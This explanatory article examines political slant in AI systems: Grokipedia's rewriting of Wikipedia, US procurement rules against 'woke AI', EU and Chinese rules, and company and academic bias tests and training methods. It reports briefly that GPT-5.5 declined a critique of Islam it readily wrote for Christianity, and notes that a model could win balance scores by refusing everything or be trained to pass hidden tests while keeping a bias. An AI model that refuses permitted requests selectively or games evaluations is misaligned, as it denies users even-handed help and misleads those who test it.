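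Grokipedia may have prompted more editing on Wikipedia. Bayer and Mitchsavl describe a study in which the economists Tin Cheuk Leung and Koleman Strumpf examined 1.4 million Wikipedia pages about notable people. In the three weeks after Grokipedia's launch, pages with a Grokipedia counterpart gained more edits than similar pages without one, and the increase was larger where the two versions differed more. This result covers only a short period, and more edits don't necessarily make an article better.

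### Did Grok replace Wikipedia's slant or amplify it?

Grok seems to have done some of each. The shift towards right-leaning sources and the more favourable treatment of the economic right look like partial substitution, since much of the text still comes from Wikipedia and most of the news sources still lean left.

The change in the politicians' biographies looks more like amplification than correction. Correcting a left-leaning encyclopedia should move articles to the right, or leave them alone where they were already fair, but the biographies of the most liberal Democrats moved further left. Wikipedia's biographies already differed with the politician's ideology, and Grok roughly doubled the difference. If a neutral biography should read the same way whoever it is about, Grok made the biographies less neutral.

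To establish substitution, researchers would need to test a second corrector with a different slant. The closest evidence so far is a study by Matthew Shu and colleagues that Bayer and Mitchsavl summarise. People read about two American strikes either in Wikipedia's words or in summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The summaries were accurate, but their readers ended up with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's readers did. So one company's model seems to have moved an account to the left of Wikipedia while another's moved many articles to the right, as we'd expect if the direction depends on the corrector. But the studies used different tasks and topics, and Shu's measured readers' opinions while the others measured text.

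It's also unclear whether the slant comes from Grok's training or from xAI's instructions. Yasseri and Mohammadi suspect a decision by Grokipedia's creators, because the shift is strongest in contested subjects, but xAI hasn't published the prompts. Koch and Posztos suggest that a model may tend to write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, and other companies' models might do the same. Giving several models the same biographies and a plain instruction to correct errors would help tell these explanations apart.

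### Would a model trained on Grokipedia share its slant?

None of these studies trained a language model on Grokipedia. Rozado has some indirect evidence that Wikipedia's slant carries over to language models. He trained word embeddings on all of Wikipedia's articles and measured how closely they associated political names with positive and negative words. These associations had a mild to moderate correlation with those in OpenAI's embeddings. But OpenAI's embeddings came from a much larger corpus, and newspapers or other websites could be the source of the associations in both.

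Grokipedia would also make up very little of a normal pretraining corpus. If all 885,279 launch articles averaged 7,662 words, the figure Yasseri and Mohammadi found, they would total about 7 billion words, well under 1% of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. But a developer could repeat them many times, as developers often do with text they consider high quality. Musk also planned to rewrite the whole corpus, not just an encyclopedia. Post-training might then weaken or reverse what the model had learned.

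Chatbots that search the web already use Grokipedia, so it can influence other models even if they aren't trained on it. According to Koch and Posztos, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Triedman and Mantzarlis have published their copy of Grokipedia, so researchers could train two small models in the same way, one on Wikipedia articles and the other on an equal amount of text from Grokipedia articles with the same titles. Both models could then write about politicians whose biographies had been left out of training. If the lean of the Grokipedia model's writing rose more steeply with the politicians' voting scores, that model would have learned the stretching from Grok's rewriting.

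## Who decides what counts as bias?

Every comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia depended on someone's idea of a neutral article. Readers can disagree with the standard researchers pick for one study. But the standards that governments and companies pick affect which models people can use, and these standards differ so much that one authority may demand a correction that another would call bias.

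### The US government as a customer

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two "unbiased AI principles". It doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and science, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in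 a reasonable time can lose the contract and be charged for removing the model.

The order's definition of DEI combines several kinds of bias. Suppressing facts about race or sex is a factual error, and discriminating by race or sex is unequal treatment. But the definition also includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which was historically inaccurate.

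Objecting to certain concepts can conflict with demanding truthful answers. Suppose an official asks a model why employers respond less often to Black applicants than to White applicants with matching CVs. Researchers have proposed unconscious bias as one explanation, so a truthful answer would probably mention it. Someone who applied the definition of DEI literally could say that answer fits it.

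Because the order covers only political judgements that are encoded "intentionally", it might apply to a developer who evened out the left lean of Olmo 3's pretraining data, but not to one who kept it. The order is therefore stricter on deliberate corrections than on a slant that came with the data. Vendors can still comply if they disclose such judgements by publishing a model's instructions, specifications or test results.

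The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. How much the order has changed models is unclear. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, in a test of seven chatbots with political quizzes, only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington.

### Turning the principles into contracts

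In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, details of training that affected accuracy, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's regulations.

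This guidance mostly requires disclosure. It doesn't rule out any particular model, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The guidance repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was telling its contracting staff to put the principles in all new orders for language models. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

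The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, wrote three versions of its own contract clause in 2026. The table draws on *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) for the drafts and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) for the final text.

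| Version | What the contractor had to do | What counted as bias |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model followed the principles | Manipulating answers in favour of dogma, with DEI as the example |
| June draft | Ensure that it did | Manipulating answers in favour of any "ideological dogma", including through the choice of training data |
| Final clause | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy, science and objectivity first | The government may test for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses |

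The June draft was the strictest. CGP (2026), an association of government contractors, replied that most of its members use or adapt other companies' models and so can't guarantee that those models are neutral. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to parts of the draft.

Under that draft, the government could test a model without warning and keep its test questions secret unless it acted on the results. Secrecy prevents a developer from training a model to pass the test while leaving the bias in place elsewhere. But it also leaves the contractor unsure what standard it has to meet, and outsiders can't check whether the questions are themselves slanted.

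The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), she worries that an agency could label any content it dislikes "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political pressure, though an administration could still stretch the meaning of words like "objectivity".

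The executive order remains in force, and contractors must still show on request how they test for the unbiased AI principles. So the official definition still applies, but the contract used to enforce it no longer states it.

### Europe, China and a clash of rules

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. Developers must examine the data for biases likely to endanger health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. A company can't lawfully sell a high-risk system in the EU without meeting these requirements.

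An amendment that came into force in July 2026 gave developers more time to comply with the law. For systems used in fields such as employment and education, it moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI inside regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of August 2, 2028.

The amendment also makes some checks for bias easier. To tell whether a hiring program treats ethnic groups alike, a developer has to know or estimate the applicants' ethnicity, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

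The main weakness of Article 10 is that it doesn't specify which measure of fairness developers should use. Since reasonable measures can conflict, the developer has to choose one and hope that regulators and courts agree.

China sets a political baseline directly. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which apply to services for the Chinese public, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They also require providers to take steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, religion, sex and other traits when choosing training data. The discrimination rule resembles European law, but the "core socialist values" rule requires a slant, because the ruling party decides which political content is acceptable. A model that gave the party's critics equal space would probably break the rules.

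The American and European rules could clash over the hiring data from earlier, in which a manager labelled fewer people qualified in group B than in group A. Suppose a company trains a screening model on these labels, and its review suggests the manager was prejudiced. Once Article 10 applies, the company would have to act. It might give more weight to the people in group B whom the manager labelled qualified, so that the model shortlists the two groups at similar rates.

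A US agency considering buying the same model could ask what the company changed to comply with foreign regulations. If the groups were racial and the agency's officials believed the manager had judged everyone correctly, they could call the correction a manipulation of racial representation. No one could settle the dispute from the labels alone. The company might satisfy the American rule by disclosing the change, and it could also sell different versions in the two markets.

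### Companies write their own tests

Few of these official rules explain how to measure a chatbot's political slant, so companies have written their own definitions and can retrain their models based on what they measure. But a company that defines bias, writes the test and trains the model can tailor each to the others.

In October 2025 OpenAI published a test that scores each answer separately for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unevenly, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic's test, published a month later, uses pairs of requests from opposite sides of a dispute. A model does well if it helps with both, or if it declines both when neither is acceptable.

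Comparing a model's answers can reveal a double standard even when each answer could be defended on its own. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. When asked to attack Christianity and then Islam, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam. Instead, it wrote a shorter critique that blamed extremists and particular laws, and stressed how varied Muslims are.

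Phan and colleagues define bias as inconsistency. By their definition, someone who hates cats isn't biased against cats if they hate all animals equally. Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. In separate requests, they ask a model to describe each subject as good, bad, right and wrong. They word each request five ways, for a total of 1,000 paired comparisons.

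The judge, another language model, gives two scores. One measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar framing and tone, and the other measures how fully each answer does what the user asked. The second score matters because a model could get a perfect first score by refusing every request.

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked chatbots political questions and recorded whether their answers contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the newspaper limited answers to 30 words and used no information about the user.

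### Do the rankings agree?

The table compares four models that appear in several of these tests. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test as well as their own. They also placed most of the models on a scale of policy preferences, on which Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. For Claude, the *Post* tested Opus 4.8, and the other columns show results for Opus 4.7.

| Model | *Post*: only left-leaning arguments | Phan and colleagues: average of framing and helpfulness | Anthropic's test: even-handed | Policy scale |
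|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 57.2% | 90% | −8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under 10% | 56.6% | 91% | not given |
| Claude Opus | 43% | 51.8% | 90% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | more often than only right-leaning ones | 48.4% | 53% | +3.0 |

The models rank differently from test to test. The *Post* found a large difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but the two are almost level on both tests that use pairs. Grok 4.3 looks the most balanced of the three models on the policy scale because its score is closest to zero. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok also gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the *Post*'s test. However, Grok comes last on both tests of consistency.

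These results can all be correct. A model might write equally good speeches for and against gun control when asked, but favour gun control when a user asks for its view in 30 words. It would count as fair on Anthropic's test but not on the *Post*'s. The word limit probably added to the difference by forcing models to leave things out, although Gemini usually included both sides.

The policy scale doesn't have a neutral zero either. Phan and colleagues took the scale from earlier work in which Llama 3.3 simulated the preferences of 38 politicians and party platforms. Where zero falls depends on which politicians the researchers included and how well Llama imitated them.

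The company that made a model is also a poor guide to its result. In Phan and colleagues' own test, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average of the commercial models, at 67.5%, while Grok 4.3 had the worst. A government or customer who chose a model based on one test could easily have chosen differently with another test, or a few months later.

### The choices inside a consistency test

Even a consistency standard, which only requires a model to treat both sides alike, depends on someone deciding what the two sides are. Phan and colleagues pair the *Guardian* with the *Daily Mail*, and systemic racism with rugged individualism. If one newspaper makes more factual errors than the other, an honest answer should rate it as less reliable. Systemic racism is a claim about how institutions work, while rugged individualism is an attitude, so it's hard to say what treating them alike would mean.

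The judge's instructions contain political judgements too. They list 38 techniques that can slant an answer, including giving members of a group preferential treatment in hiring. People who see this as a remedy for past discrimination would not call it manipulation. The list also includes false balance, which means giving equal space to arguments that are not equally strong. Including it is sensible, but the judge then has to decide which arguments are stronger before deciding whether the model was consistent.

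How the scores are combined also matters. The helpfulness score is called "Helpfulness Consistency", but it averages over individual answers. If a full answer counts as 100, a partial one as 50 and a refusal as 0, a model that fully helps the left and always refuses the right scores 50, the same as a model that gives both sides partial answers. The helpfulness score alone can't distinguish the two models, though the framing score probably would.

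Giving framing and helpfulness equal weight is another choice. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its consumer app, the model's framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. They conclude that the instructions left overall consistency essentially unchanged. A government department that cared mainly about balance could see the same results as a clear improvement.

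### Training a model to meet the definition

A company can use such a test to correct a model as well as to grade it. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on about 1,000 political prompts. For the prompts about framing, Gemini first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. It then scored Qwen's answers by how close they came to the midpoint between the two, and separately by how helpful they were. Training rewarded

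reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the two are multiplied, a balanced refusal earns no reward. If they had been added, the model could have earned half the reward by avoiding every question.

The framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and the helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Some of these gains may have come from training with much the same list of techniques as the test uses. Anthropic's test has different requests, so the rise there from 82% to 98% is better evidence.

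The training also reduced bias on topics it hadn't targeted. Before the training, Qwen's choices between imagined outcomes implicitly weighted the lives of White people typically about 38 times as heavily as those of other racial groups. Afterwards, it was about 3.3 times. The gaps between religions and between political groups shrank too. This is the opposite of displacement, but one model is not enough to show that it would happen in general.

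The result still depends on how Gemini represents left and right. Suppose Gemini's left-leaning answer sits at −6 and its right-leaning answer at +2, on a scale where zero is the true centre of opinion. The training would then reward answers at −2. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model would inherit such an error as its definition of "balanced". They checked the answers of several models before choosing Gemini but haven't tried the method with answers written by people from each side.

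### Who labels the examples?

Most corrections depend on people who mark text as toxic, helpful or biased, and their politics can affect the labels. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues asked Americans of different backgrounds to rate offensive posts. Conservative raters, and raters who agreed more with racist statements, were less likely to mark anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to mark African American English as toxic. Filters trained on different groups' labels would therefore remove different people's writing.

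Developers often settle disagreements by majority vote, which makes recruitment important. Suppose that 70% of the available raters would call a certain joke toxic. If three of them vote, the chance that at least two do so is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If a second company recruits from a population in which only 40% find the joke toxic, the chance of a toxic label falls to 0.352. Both companies use the same instructions, joke and voting rule, but only the first will usually label the joke toxic. Hiring more raters from the same populations widens the gap, because the majority view in each population then wins more often.

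A company could keep every rater's label instead of only the majority label, so that the model learns that people disagree. It would still have to decide how the model should treat a joke that 40% of people find toxic. The company also writes the raters' instructions, and may tell them to judge whether a post would offend them, would offend its target, or breaks one of the company's rules. Raters who carefully follow the third instruction are mostly applying the company's opinion.

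Language models now do much of this labelling. Phan and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it doesn't need people to label political content. Using a model is cheaper, and a model can apply the same instructions to every example. But Gemini, which judged Qwen's answers during training, has political biases, and different models can judge the same article very differently. Replacing human raters with a model gives more power to whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions.

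### Can the public share the decision?

Wikipedia has the longest record of sharing such decisions. Its neutrality policy requires articles to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion. Anyone can propose a change and argue for it in public. Disagreement among editors may help. Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues reported in 2019 that articles tended to be of higher quality when their editors had a mix of political leanings than when they all leaned the same way. But mixed groups may also be drawn to articles that get more attention, which could explain part of the difference.

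Open editing hasn't removed Wikipedia's mild left lean, and the site's neutrality policy may be part of the reason. The policy requires articles to represent views in proportion to their presence in reliable sources, but editors decide which sources are reliable, so they can follow the policy exactly and still produce slanted articles.

Public votes are another possibility. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The public's principles and Anthropic's overlapped by about half. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias on BBQ, the test about people in short scenes. But the organisers still chose whom to invite, which statements to merge and how to turn the results into training material, and another country's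 public might have voted differently.

Phan and colleagues suggest aiming for the views of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people discuss an issue and recommend a policy. They prefer this to taking the midpoint on every issue, because the midpoint may not be what most people would agree on. They also mention a cheaper version with language models in place of the citizens. That would bring the original problem back, since a model that inaccurately predicts the views of conservatives or socialists would cast their votes wrongly.

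When developers publish their training data, outsiders can check their decisions, even though they don't get to make them. Outsiders could measure the slant of Olmo 3's data only because its developers published the data, and they can't do the same for Grok. GSA's final clause slightly rewards openness. Will reports that contractors don't have to apply its foreign-control rules to models whose code, weights and data are all public. The exception doesn't cover models whose weights alone are public.

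Even a short statement of a company's aims would be useful. Ceren Budak, who studies political behaviour online, says in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that people should know companies' "current value systems" so that they understand what they are using. But a statement doesn't give users any say in those values, and most people will never read it.

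Users would have more choice if companies offered models with openly different values. This could suit people who distrust any single idea of neutrality, but it could also reinforce what they already believe or persuade them without their noticing. The University of Washington describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from a liberal-slanted, conservative-slanted or unmodified version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties tended to move towards the slant of the version they used, even when it conflicted with their own politics.

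A company's description of its model's values can also be inaccurate. The social media company Gab says it built its model Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". In the *Post*'s test, according to The Decoder, Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Either Gab failed to give Arya the politics it advertised, or Gab and the *Post* disagree about what counts as left-leaning. A customer can't tell which from Gab's description and would need to see the test questions and Arya's answers.
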